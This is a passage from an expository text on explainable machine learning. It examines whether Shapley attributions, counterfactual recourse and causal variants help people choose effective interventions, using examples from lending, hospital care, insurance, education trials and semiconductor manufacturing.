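In their loan experiment, Chen and colleagues used records of applicants from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They moved each applicant's inputs to their averages in Shapley order, overwriting one number at a time and rerunning the model, and the predicted odds of default fell. Because no applicant took any action, the experiment does not show that attributions lead to useful actions, although Chen and colleagues speak of letting each applicant "modify their risk". The inputs also included age, which applicants cannot change.

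Two quantities are easy to confuse here. If f is the model and x the applicant's record, the effects of changing one input from an old value to a new one are

effect on the score: f(x with the new value) − f(x)

effect on the outcome: P(default | do(new value)) − P(default | do(old value))

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that someone sets the input to a value in the world, rather than only observing that value.

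Chen and colleagues measured the effect on the score. To measure the effect on default, a lender would have to change something for some borrowers and not for others, lend to both groups and see who repaid. The number of open bank accounts is another feature in the data. If people with many accounts default more often because they are managing several debts, closing an account will change the score but not the debts.

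The refused applicant Chen and colleagues had in mind needs a better score. But the lender wants to be repaid, and an applicant who borrows more than they can repay may be worse off than one who was refused.

### The smallest change that crosses the threshold

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* separates two questions that a refused applicant might ask: which factors led to the refusal, and how to improve the chances next time. Attributions are aimed at the first. People often use counterfactual explanations for the second, and developers compute them by solving an optimisation problem:

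minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t

Here x′ is the altered record, t is the risk threshold, and the cost measures how far x′ is from x. To calculate the cost, developers often divide the change in each input by that input's usual spread and add up the results. They can also rule out changes that make no sense, such as a lower age.

Algorithmic recourse is advice of this kind for people whom a model has turned down. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, describes it as suggesting minimum-cost improvements that would lead to the desired outcome. In the notation of *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of how predictions change the people they describe, the person takes an action a that turns the whole record x into a(x). The problem becomes

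minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(a(x)) < t

The change of notation matters because the nearest record on the other side of the threshold may be one that no action can produce. Belahcen and Mussard (2026) note in *Aumann-SHAP* that the recourse literature raises this concern.

Restricting the search to inputs that people control doesn't solve the problem. For the diabetes patient who ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, had a glucose reading of 130 and got a score of 97%, breakfast is the only input the patient controls directly. If the software may change only breakfast, the smallest change that brings the score below a threshold of 50% is 22 more grams of carbohydrate. The software calculates this with the glucose reading fixed at 130. But a patient who really ate that much more would have a reading about 9 points higher, and the score would still be 97%.

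### Better scores and better outcomes

Even advice that changes the score may not improve the outcome. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing recourse methods typically aim only to change the prediction, without considering whether the recommended action is beneficial. Some of the resulting changes are gaming, which improves the applicant's result but not their true qualifications. Others improve both. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) gives the example of paying off old debt, which raises a credit score and makes the borrower more creditworthy.

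The score and the real risk can part company in several ways:

| Change | Risk score | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| A borrower pays off an old debt | Falls | Falls |
| A borrower opens an account only because the model rewards it | Falls | Stays the same |
| A doctor stops a medicine that the patient needs | Falls | Rises |
| A hospital gives an asthma patient intensive care | Stays the same | Falls |

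The intensive-care row shows that a search over the model's inputs can't find an action the inputs don't record, even if that action is the best one available.

Gaming also makes the model less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* states that recourse recommendations should preserve the relationship between people's features and their outcomes. If thousands of borrowers open accounts they never use, having an account stops being a sign of reliability. The lender's risk scores are then too low for these borrowers, so advice meant to lower outcome risk has raised model risk.

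Good advice can also fail when places are limited. Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans and gives them to the 100 applicants with the best scores. It tells 40 refused applicants how to reach the current cut-off, and all 40 do it. The cut-off then rises, so some of them are refused again even though they did what the lender suggested. Jabbari proposes taking this shift into account when choosing who receives recommendations and what their targets should be. In experiments on synthetic and real data, individual targets could make the advice more reliable, but they required more effort from applicants. Where low or medium reliability was enough, a common target generally required less effort.

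### Building causal knowledge into the attribution

Defenders of attribution have a reply to the breakfast and BMI examples: the calculation can include what people know about causes. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but change how the software fills in the unknown inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

When the calculation sets one input, the inputs affected by that input change according to the causal graph, and the others keep their usual distribution.

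In one of their examples, a model that predicts hours of sleep is given data on obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, but uses only apnoea. Suppose a patient's apnoea lowers the prediction by 60 minutes, and the average reduction for people of the same weight is 40 minutes. If obesity causes apnoea, the causal Shapley values are 20 minutes for obesity and 40 for apnoea, because the 40 minutes that come through weight are split evenly between the two and the other 20 go to apnoea. If a shared genetic predisposition causes both conditions, setting the patient's weight would not change the apnoea, so obesity gets zero and apnoea gets all 60. In both cases, the interventional method gives 0 and 60, and the conditional method gives 20 and 40.

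This is an improvement for anyone who wants to know whether weight loss would help. But causal Shapley values still explain the model's output. When Martin and Haufe applied them to the breakfast example, a high-carbohydrate breakfast again got a negative share. This is because the calculation reveals the inputs in different orders, and in half of them it fixes glucose before it reveals breakfast. With glucose fixed, the model's output falls as carbohydrate rises.

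Another variant, do-Shapley, replaces the model's output with the real outcome. In the breakfast example, it assigns zero to both inputs. This is correct for choosing an intervention, because in this graph neither eating differently nor lowering the glucose reading would change whether the patient has diabetes. Martin and Haufe consider the result a flaw, however, because glucose is clearly informative about diabetes.

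Their own method, cc-Shapley, measures what an input adds when the calculation sets the other known inputs by intervention:

E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

Here X_j is the input under study. Breakfast gets zero, and a high BMI correctly gets a positive share. Glucose keeps a large positive share because the method still counts its observed value as evidence. cc-Shapley is therefore well suited to finding which inputs carry information about a disease, but the input with the largest share isn't necessarily the best one to treat. Unlike standard Shapley values, Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values generally don't add up to the gap between the baseline and the prediction.

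These methods require causal knowledge that an ordinary attribution doesn't. Martin and Haufe assume that the causal graph is known and that no hidden factor affects two of its variables, though they admit that the second assumption is usually an oversimplification. Their method also takes more computation, because it fits two models for each input and each group of other inputs. Heskes and colleagues assume less, and offer a version of their method for people who know only part of the causal order.

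These attribution methods need a causal graph. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes the graph is known in its worked example. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns it from data with the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence. Data alone can't always determine the graph, because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. Heskes and colleagues constructed four graphs for two inputs that all produce the same distribution of inputs, but the correct attributions depend on which graph is true.

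### When the graph is wrong

A wrong arrow in the sleep example moves 20 minutes of credit to or from obesity, and the data on the two inputs would not reveal the mistake. In larger graphs, the harm depends on the kind of error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports tests of a related attribution method on graphs with 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows corrupted. Removing or reversing true arrows made the attributions worse, while adding false ones did little harm. This suggests that a team unsure about an arrow should include it, although the tests used benchmarks with known answers and a hospital's data may behave differently.

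*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a test on census income data in which attributions changed when a more detailed graph replaced a coarse one. Attributions should change if the method relies on the graph, but this also means that two teams with the same model and data can report different causes because they drew different graphs.

Software checks may not catch an incorrect causal graph. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) simulated an online shop whose revenue depended on prices, page views and the share of visitors who bought something. Prices affected page views, and both affected the share of buyers. The researchers deliberately gave two attribution methods a simpler graph in which the three were independent, then changed prices and page views. Both methods identified the wrong root causes, and a built-in test designed to reject false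 graphs did not reject this one.

A causal graph can also be correct and still leave out a variable that matters. Suppose the pneumonia team had correctly drawn every arrow among its 46 inputs and the outcome. Asthma would have an arrow to survival, because asthma led to intensive care, which saved lives. A causal Shapley value would show asthma lowering the risk of death, which was true as long as hospitals kept treating these patients the same way. To predict what would happen if hospitals sent them home, the team would need to add treatment to the graph and find asthma patients who had received different care. In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues planned to evaluate their chosen model on a second dataset, which included outpatients.

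## Matching each case to a suitable intervention

A nurse who knows which factors she can change still has to decide what to do about them. Developers have tried to help by attaching interventions to risk rules, grouping cases with similar attributions and designing a response for each group, and acting on the input that worsens the predicted outcome most. A hospital with more high-risk patients than its nurses can help also has to choose whom to help. That choice depends on how much each patient would gain, which neither a risk score nor its explanation measures.

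### Interventions attached to risk rules

Intermountain Healthcare, the largest health system in Utah, runs a care-management programme for people with asthma. Care managers phone patients regularly and help them make appointments, but the programme has room for only some patients. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits* (Luo, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that flags the 10% of patients most likely to need emergency or inpatient care for asthma in the next year and suggests interventions for each.

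The system makes predictions with a black-box model that takes 142 inputs, and explains them with a separate set of if-then rules mined from 12 years of records. One rule is that a patient with at least 12 emergency visits and at least 21 different asthma medications in the past year will have an asthma hospital visit in the next year. To qualify, at least half of the past patients who matched a rule must have had such a visit, compared with about 4% of all patients. The rule must also cover at least 0.2% of the patients who had one.

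Mining produced 559,834 rules. The software dropped long rules when a shorter one was nearly as reliable, and an asthma specialist ruled out items that couldn't plausibly be associated with a higher risk, which left 124,506 rules. These rules are all combinations of just 208 items, so the specialist could write interventions for the items and let the software attach them to the rules. The specialist finished all the manual work within a day.

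| Item in a patient's rules | Intervention |
|---|---|
| 12 or more emergency visits in the past year | Control strategies to avoid the need for emergency care |
| 21 or more different asthma medications | Adjust prescriptions and help the patient keep to them |
| No outpatient visit in the past year | Help the patient find a primary care provider |
| Many low-income families in the neighbourhood | Living-wage programmes in the area |

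A care manager can look for a primary care provider this week but can't set up a living-wage programme. Luo and colleagues count both as actionable, a standard that all but four of the 124,506 rules meet.

On a later year's data, the rules explained 391 (89.7%) of the 436 patients whom the model had correctly flagged. This figure excludes the roughly 1,500 flagged patients who had no asthma hospital visit, and a care manager can't tell in advance who they are. Each explained patient matched 974 rules on average, but those rules contained only about 21 different actionable items. Several items also lead to the same intervention, so Luo and colleagues suggest displaying a few rules that don't repeat each other.

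The rules describe what happened to past patients, not how the black box reached its score. The model may flag only one of two patients who match the same rule, because the other has features that offset the risk. The rules are therefore of little use for finding errors in the model. Their items, like attributed inputs, may also be proxies. Luo and colleagues present the system as a set of reminders for care managers, which seems the right way to use it. They tested it on past records, so the results don't show whether patients do better when care managers see the reminders.

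### Groups with similar attributions

An organisation may prefer to design a handful of responses instead of one for each person. *Leveraging xAI for enhanced surrender risk management in life insurance products* (Bermúdez, Anaya and Belles-Sampera, 2025) examines 49,810 policies that combined life cover with savings, all from one Spanish insurer. About 9% of customers surrendered their policies in 2019, meaning that they cashed them in early.

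The team trained a random forest to predict surrenders and calculated the Shapley values for 9,961 policies it had kept aside. It then sorted these policies into 13 groups by their Shapley values, using a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar cases close together. It used a decision tree to describe the groups in terms of the original inputs, such as age and fund value. Sorting by Shapley values groups customers whom the model scores alike for similar reasons, whereas sorting by the inputs would also separate customers over differences that hardly affect the prediction.

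Some of the groups suggest different responses:

| Group | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Older policies with large funds and tax advantages, close to the end of their term | Offer better terms before the surrender fee lapses |
| Customers who have stopped paying premiums | Treat the stopped payment as a warning and offer new terms |
| Customers close to retirement with large savings | Offer a product that suits retirement |
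| New policies with no surrender fee | Review the rules on fees |

These proposals are more useful for strategy than for individual cases. The insurer's fee usually lapses after ten years, so the insurer could plan to contact every customer with a large fund shortly before then. It could also test the offer by making it to a random half of these customers.

The predictions are weak, however. Only about 15% of the customers whom the model expected to surrender did so that year, so most offers would go to people who would have stayed anyway. Bermúdez and colleagues suggest treating those who stayed as customers who may leave in later years. That may be true, but one year of data can't test it, and almost any false alarm could be excused the same way. The customers' motives are also guesswork, because the model has their age and fund value but not what they plan to do with the money. Nobody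 tested the responses on customers, and a fee that keeps people from leaving may benefit the insurer more than the customer.

### Acting on the most harmful input

The simplest way to turn an attribution into advice is to find the input that contributes most to a bad predicted outcome and work on that. *Using Machine Learning Explainability Methods to Personalize Interventions for Students* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach in a randomised trial with 73 students who had taken at most one college statistics course.

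Each student took a 12-question test, spent up to an hour on a website with 12 short statistics topics, and then took a second test on the same concepts. Each topic had a text and a three-question quiz. After 30, 40 and 50 minutes, the website recommended a topic to study. Students who wanted to finish early got a recommendation before they left.

For 36 students, the recommendation came from SHAP. A random forest predicted each student's final score from 25 inputs: the first test score, the 12 quiz scores and the 12 reading times. The website then recommended the topic whose quiz score or reading time had the most negative Shapley value. One student had spent no time reading topics 7 and 8. Not reading topic 7 lowered the student's predicted final score by 3.9 points and not reading topic 8 lowered it by 6.2, so the website recommended topic 8.

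The other 37 students got their advice from a fixed rule, which was to study a topic they hadn't opened yet or, if they had opened them all, to return to the one they had spent the least time reading.

| | SHAP advice | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average on first test | 50.2% | 47.1% |
| Average on final test | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Average gain, in points | 10.88 | 18.03 |

The fixed-rule group gained about 7 points more than the SHAP group, which is a little less than one question on the test. Hur and colleagues had expected the SHAP group to learn more. The p-value was .058, so if the two kinds of advice were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. A second measure, the Bayes factor, was 2.24, meaning that the results were about twice as likely if the groups truly differed as if they didn't,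 which is weak evidence of a difference.

The trial by Hur and colleagues is too small to support their conclusion that the two kinds of advice helped students to a similar degree. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a 0.3-point advantage for SHAP to a 14.6-point advantage for the fixed rule. The two kinds of advice could have been equally good, or the SHAP advice could have been much worse. The data make a large advantage for SHAP unlikely, at least with this model and course.

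The model was a poor basis for advice. The team trained it on only 58 students. In cross-validation, which tests a model on students left out of its training, it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in final scores (R² = .262). Its typical error was 15 points, twice the gap between the groups. With so little data, the most negative Shapley value may often have reflected noise.

Even with a better model, the topic with the most negative Shapley value may not be the one where more study would help most. Hur and colleagues recalculated the value for one student and one topic as reading time increased, and found that it rose until about 140 seconds and then levelled off. A student needs the topic with the largest expected gain from the next few minutes of work, and the current deficit is only a rough guide to that gain.

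Chance may also have hurt the SHAP group. Only 26 of its 36 students studied anything after their first recommendation, compared with 34 of 37 in the other group. The rest, ten in the SHAP group and three in the other, seem to have received their only recommendation as they were leaving. If so, they had decided to stop before they saw any advice, so the advice can't have caused the imbalance.

The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether either kind helped. Both groups improved, but they had just spent up to an hour on material that was mostly new to them, and Hur and colleagues note that studying almost any topic may have been useful. Based on the spread in this trial, a new trial would need about 160 students per group to detect a 5-point difference reliably. It should keep the fixed rule as the comparison, because a teacher can write one in a minute without training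 data.

### Choosing people by risk or by benefit

Suppose a hospital has 100 places in a home-visit programme. Hospitals usually give such places to the patients with the highest risk scores. Liu and colleagues contrast this with choosing patients by treatment effect, which is how much an intervention changes the outcome compared with not intervening.

Let Y(0) be 1 if the harmful event would happen to a person without help, and Y(1) be 1 if it would happen with help. Otherwise, they are 0. For a person with inputs x, the two policies are

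by risk: help if E[ Y(0) | X = x ] > t

by effect: help if E[ Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x ] > t

Here E is the average over people with those inputs, and the hospital sets t so that it selects as many people as it has places. (Liu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order because their formula is for good outcomes.) Choosing by risk uses only Y(0), so it ignores what happens to people once they get help.

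The two policies can lead to very different results:

| Patients | Risk without help | Risk with help | Events prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Moderately ill | 35% | 20% | 15 |

A hospital would prevent 15 events by giving all its home-visit places to the moderately ill, for whom the visits have the most effect, but only 2 by giving them all to the very ill, who have the highest risk. The risk scores may be perfectly accurate in both cases. Home visits might do little for the very ill because their disease is too advanced, or because they need a specialist instead.

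The two policies select the same patients if help reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If home visits cut each patient's risk by a quarter, 100 places would prevent 15 events if given to the very ill and about 9 if given to the moderately ill, so it would be right to choose the patients with the highest scores. The hospital therefore needs to find out how its programme's effect changes with risk, which it can't learn from a more accurate risk model.

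Sometimes a prediction is enough to decide what to do. Liu and colleagues borrow an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a weather forecast. The umbrella works whenever it rains, and carrying it doesn't change the weather. A prediction could also be enough for a Los Angeles County programme that offers cash to people predicted to be at risk of losing their homes, provided the money prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise face it. A doctor choosing a drug needs more than a prediction, because the drug changes the outcome and may do so differently for each patient.

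#### Why effects are harder to estimate

Nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person, so a hospital can't check an individual's treatment effect the way it checks a risk score, by waiting to see who returns. It has to compare groups, ideally by offering help to a random half of its patients and then comparing outcomes between patients with similar inputs who were and weren't offered it. This takes many more patients than estimating risk does, especially if the groups are small.

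Ordinary records can replace a trial only under strong assumptions. They must include everything that influenced both who got help and how patients fared, and for every kind of patient, they must include some who got help and some who didn't. The pneumonia data failed the second condition because they contained no asthma patients treated at home.

An ordinary risk model doesn't necessarily estimate the risk someone would face without help either. The pneumonia model's scores for asthma patients were too low for that purpose because they reflected the intensive care those patients received. Scores can also be too high if they rest on data from before a reform that reduced the risk. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson, who call these "zombie predictions".

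#### Supervised release in Cook County

For a time, Cook County, Illinois, used a chart to recommend supervised release, which involved electronic monitoring, for defendants awaiting trial whose predicted risk was above certain levels. The chart relied on the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that predicts whether a released person will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

Liu and colleagues estimated how much supervision reduced missed court dates for defendants of different races and levels of risk. On average, the reduction was somewhat larger for people at higher risk, which favours using risk to decide whom to supervise. But at similar levels of risk, the estimated effects tended to be larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. Using a single risk threshold would therefore mean supervising some people even though it did little to get them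 to court, and not supervising others for whom it would have done more.

Choosing whom to monitor by the estimated effect isn't clearly an improvement here. Monitoring is a form of help, but it also restricts people who haven't been convicted. The estimates come from past decisions rather than a randomised trial, and Liu and colleagues assume for the exercise that judges follow every recommendation, though in practice they don't. Liu and colleagues say the analysis can't settle what the county should do, but they argue that anyone who wants more scrutiny for high-risk defendants should defend it on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

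Another of their examples is an American programme that scores people claiming unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 on how long they are likely to need it, and requires those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Black and colleagues improved on earlier models' predictions but found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so ranking claimants more accurately would do little to improve the programme's results.

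#### The case for serving the neediest first

Many people think that those in the worst position have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more. Treatment effects can't refute this moral view, but they can be used to estimate how much benefit is lost by following it. In the home-visit example, giving all the places to the very ill prevents 13 fewer events than giving them to the moderately ill. For the two choices to be equally good, the hospital would have to value preventing an event among the very ill 7.5 times as much as preventing one among the moderately ill. That could be reasonable if the event is usually fatal for the very ill and means a short hospital stay for everyone else. Home visits may also bring relief and company, which a count of events leaves out.

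Liu and colleagues also point out that risk is much easier to estimate than a treatment effect. An organisation with little data may do better with a sound risk ranking than with noisy estimates of benefit. Staff can also explain more easily why the sickest person got the place.

A hospital can also compromise by splitting the 100 places evenly between the two groups, which would prevent 8 or 9 events. If it chose at random among eligible patients, it could also measure the effect of home visits in both groups. Liu and colleagues mention work on reminders for financial-aid applications that combines predicted outcomes with estimated effects. Whatever mix an organisation chooses, it should state its aim openly, because ranking by risk already favours one aim.

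### A chip factory that acted on attributions

The best result for attribution-guided action comes from semiconductor manufacturing. For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes high-power semiconductors. Each chip goes through a long series of processes, and the manufacturer often can't tell whether it works until the end. By then, the manufacturer may have thousands of interrelated measurements for each chip but no clear idea which process caused a fault.

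The team trained a model to predict yield, the share of good chips, from these production measurements. It then used SHAP values to rank the processes by how much each contributed to the variation in yield. Engineers used the ranking to decide where to look, then chose what to do there. They might change a setting directly, such as a temperature, or send the chips through different equipment. The ranking let them concentrate on a few processes, because asking experts to list every possible action for every process would have been too expensive.

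After the factory made the changes, yield loss (the share of chips lost to faults) was 21.7% lower than the average in the earlier data. For example, if 10% of chips had been faulty before, about 7.8% would be faulty afterwards. The company later used the method on another chip and reduced yield loss by 51.3%.

This is much stronger evidence than a falling risk score, because the engineers changed a real process and counted real chips. But it doesn't show how much SHAP contributed, because the comparison was with average past yield, so the gain also includes the effects of the engineers' knowledge and their close attention to a few processes. Senoner and colleagues report that traditional methods can miss important causes of poor quality, which suggests that the ranking added something. A direct test would give one team of engineers the SHAP ranking and another team a conventional one, then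 compare the yields.

Factories are also well suited to this approach. Engineers can change a machine setting exactly, repeat the change on thousands of chips and see the outcome soon. If they pick a process that doesn't matter, they lose some time and money, whereas a hospital that acts on a misleading attribution may harm a patient and may not find out for months.

### Warnings and advisers in education

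Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows that a good prediction may achieve little by itself. It gives schools an estimate of each pupil's chance of graduating on time. Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in 2023 using nearly a decade of data and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised the graduation rate slightly, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

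A school that receives risk scores still has the same number of tutors and counsellors, and its teachers may already know which pupils are struggling. Individual scores may also be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues cite findings that simple predictions based only on a neighbourhood or district can compete with much more complex ones. Where that holds, a state might do as well by giving more money to certain schools as by flagging pupils within them.

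Other schools have had more success. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites an experiment by Faria and colleagues in which early-warning systems helped reduce chronic absence and course failure. A school can affect these outcomes within a year more easily than it can affect graduation.

#### Georgia State's advisers

Georgia State University's programme, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), combined predictions with a great deal of help, giving each student a dedicated adviser for three years. According to Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*, advisers helped students with important academic choices, drew up degree plans and received alerts when a student went off track. Students in the control group got the university's usual advising. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports a 7-point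 rise in Georgia State's graduation rate after six years. A presentation from APLU (2023), an association of public universities, puts the gain for Black students at 15 points.

The advisers probably explain part of the difference between Georgia State's 7-point effect and Wisconsin's near-zero effect, but Georgia State was only one of 11 universities in the trial. Across all 11, with 10,946 low-income or first-generation students, Arnold Ventures reports no effect on degree completion or on whether students stayed enrolled after four years. The university that developed a programme is likely to run it unusually well, and the best result among several sites tends to overstate the programme's effect.

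How campuses delivered the advising seems to have affected the results. University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* reports positive results at five campuses after three years, with statistically significant results at the three that followed the programme most closely. All three kept to about 150 students per adviser, contacted students on a regular schedule and planned degrees with them. The universities didn't assign these features at random, so the features may just be signs of a well-run campus. Still, the results fit the view that an alert is useful when someone has time to respond to it.

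The trial also cannot show how much the predictions added. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes that the programme used advising meetings as well as alerts to identify students who needed support. An adviser who meets a student regularly would probably learn about a failed course without an algorithm. To measure the value of the alerts, the universities would have needed another group with the same advisers and degree plans but no alerts.

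#### Outreach at Massey University

At Massey University in New Zealand, a model estimates daily how likely each student is to complete their qualification. Support staff use these estimates to help decide whom to contact by email, phone or text. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) compared 1,859 students who received support with similar students who didn't.

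The team matched students on degree programme, past results and other characteristics, giving most weight to the risk score in the month before contact. This score also reflects recent activity on the university's learning website, so matching on it helps avoid comparing supported students with those who had already quietly given up. The team then used a doubly robust estimate, which combines a model of who receives support with a model of how students perform. The estimate is valid if either model is correct, as long as the data include every important difference between the groups.

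Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses that year (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.34). They also passed 0.61 more courses, but that interval ranged from 0.45 fewer to 1.60 more. The result for failed courses is encouraging. Susnjak and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would have to change the odds of receiving support by about 2.5 times to explain it away.

Over their whole time at the university, supported students had failed 3.60 fewer courses than their matches. Only 0.78 of that difference arose in the year of the support, and only 78 of the students had support in more than one year. Most of the gap therefore seems to have existed before staff contacted the students. If the supported students were already doing better in ways the matching missed, the 0.78 may also overstate the effect of the support.

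Explanations had little to do with the outcome. Susnjak and colleagues used SHAP to check that the model relied on sensible inputs, such as recent failures and grades, while staff used the risk score to prioritise outreach. The matched students had similar scores, so the comparison mostly estimates the effect of contact at a given level of risk. The study also counts every kind of contact as the same treatment, so it can't show whether a text message works as well as a long conversation.

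A trial by Herodotou and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden differences by randomly choosing which students received a motivational contact, from a group with a predicted 31% to 40% chance of completing. More of the contacted students stayed on. This is good evidence that contact can help students in that range, though it doesn't show whether students at lower or higher risk would have gained more.

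Studies that measure only a student's first reaction are harder to interpret. In *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025) sent carefully written emails to students who a model predicted would fail a programming course. Within two weeks, more than 30% had visited activities they had previously skipped. This suggests that students read the emails, but opening an activity doesn't mean a student will pass the course.

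### Separating prediction, explanation and help

An organisation that wants to know what an explanation adds needs to vary the explanation while keeping the help the same. A hospital could randomly assign its wards to four arrangements. The following figures are invented, for 1,000 patients under each arrangement and 100 places in the home-visit programme:

| Arrangement | Readmissions |
|---|---|
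| No home visits | 150 |
| Visits to 100 patients whom nurses choose without a model | 142 |
| Visits to the 100 patients with the highest scores | 136 |
| Visits to the 100 patients with the highest scores, with an explanation for the nurse | 134 |

Home visits prevent 8 readmissions when nurses choose the patients. Choosing them by score prevents another 6, and adding explanations prevents 2 more. A hospital that compared only the top and bottom rows would see 16 fewer readmissions and might credit the whole reduction to its explainable AI system.

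The hospital has to count readmissions among all 1,000 patients, because nurses and the model choose different people for visits. If it counted only the patients who got visits, those chosen by the model would seem to do worse because they were sicker to begin with.

Measuring the explanation's effect is easier in one respect, since the same kind of patients receive visits with and without it. But the effect is likely to be small. If 31 of the 100 visited patients return when nurses don't see explanations and 29 return when they do, a trial would need about 8,200 visited patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned whole wards to each group. Few hospitals could run that trial alone. A smaller trial could measure whether nurses who see an explanation choose a more suitable action for the patient, as judged by clinicians who don't know which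 nurses saw one.

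## Warning early enough without too many false alarms

A nurse has several days to arrange a home visit for a patient who has just left hospital, but a patient on a ward whose breathing is failing may need help within the hour. Warnings on the ward have to come early enough for staff to act, but if they come too often, staff stop taking them seriously.

### Lead time and alert load

A hospital can measure lead time from the first alert about a patient:

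lead time = time of the event − time of the first alert

Staff can't use all of the time between an alert and the event it predicts. Suppose a patient goes into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, two hours after an alert. If a doctor takes 20 minutes to arrive and the blood results take another hour, 40 minutes remain for treatment to work.

Alert load is the number of warnings, including false ones, that staff must handle in a given period. A hospital that wants earlier warnings usually has to accept a higher alert load. For example, it could lower the threshold at which a patient's risk score triggers an alert. If a patient's score rises by 5 points an hour, a threshold of 50 gives two hours' more warning than a threshold of 60. But some patients reach 50 and then recover without reaching 60, and each of them would now set off an alert too.

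The other way is to predict further ahead, when fewer signs are available. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis algorithm called SERA, which uses doctors' notes as well as vital signs and laboratory results. Its AUROC was 0.94 at 12 hours before sepsis began, 0.90 at 24 hours and 0.87 at 48 hours.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

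Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, 2% of whom will deteriorate. Its model flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate (a sensitivity of 80%) and 10% of those who won't (a specificity of 90%). It therefore flags 16 of the 20 patients who will deteriorate and 98 of the other 980. Staff get 114 alerts, and only 14% of them are right.

This percentage is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If p is the proportion of patients who will deteriorate,

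PPV = sensitivity × p / [ sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) ]

Most alerts are false because stable patients outnumber those who deteriorate by 49 to 1. On a sicker ward, where 10% of patients deteriorate, the same model would produce 80 true and 90 false alerts per 1,000 patients, so 47% of alerts would be correct.

Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. With invented but typical figures for the first ward:

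| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 8% |

Lowering the alert threshold from high to middle adds about 12 false alerts for each extra patient caught, and lowering it from middle to low adds 49 for each extra patient.

### What an explanation could add, and what it could cost

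If each alert takes 10 minutes to check, the 114 alerts take 19 hours, including more than 16 hours on false alarms. An explanation can shorten this work when the nurse has information the model lacks. For example, an alert may list a fast pulse as its main reason when the nurse has just helped the patient back from a walk. She can take the pulse again and dismiss the alert in two minutes. Staff would save about six and a half hours if explanations let them dismiss half the false alarms this quickly.

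When an alert is correct, the explanation may suggest what to check first. A nurse who reads that a patient's breathing has slowed since the last dose of morphine can start by checking the breathing and the morphine. If the alert said only "high risk", she would have to work out where to start, which would leave less of the lead time for helping the patient.

But staff may also dismiss true alerts because the reasons given look harmless. If they wrongly dismissed 2 of the 16, the hospital would act on 14, and its effective sensitivity would fall from 80% to 70%. It would still do better than by raising the threshold, which also removes 49 false alerts but misses four more patients. If staff wrongly dismissed five, the hospital would do better to raise the threshold and leave out the explanations.

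### Prescience

During an operation, anaesthetists monitor the patient's blood oxygen, but the monitor shows a fall only once it has begun. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues at the University of Washington built Prescience, an early attempt to predict these falls and explain the warnings to doctors. They described it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; journal version 2018).

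The team used records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. These included minute-by-minute readings from patient monitors and anaesthesia machines, along with drugs, laboratory results, diagnoses and details such as age and weight. The team defined hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, as a saturation of 92% or less. One model estimated before surgery whether hypoxaemia would occur at any point in the operation. A second model, trained on about eight million moments in past operations, used 3,905 inputs to estimate the risk for the next five minutes.

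The screen showed how the patient's current odds of hypoxaemia compared with typical odds, and which factors accounted for the difference. Purple marked factors that raised the risk and green marked those that lowered it. One example worked out as

0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.4 (low tidal volume) × 1.9 (high body mass index) × 1.2 (other factors) = 2.4

Tidal volume is the amount of gas the patient exhales with each breath. The anaesthetist can't change body mass index, the largest factor here, during surgery, but she can do something about shallow breaths. In another recorded operation, the predicted risk jumped mainly because the tidal volume had dropped, and the patient did become hypoxaemic.

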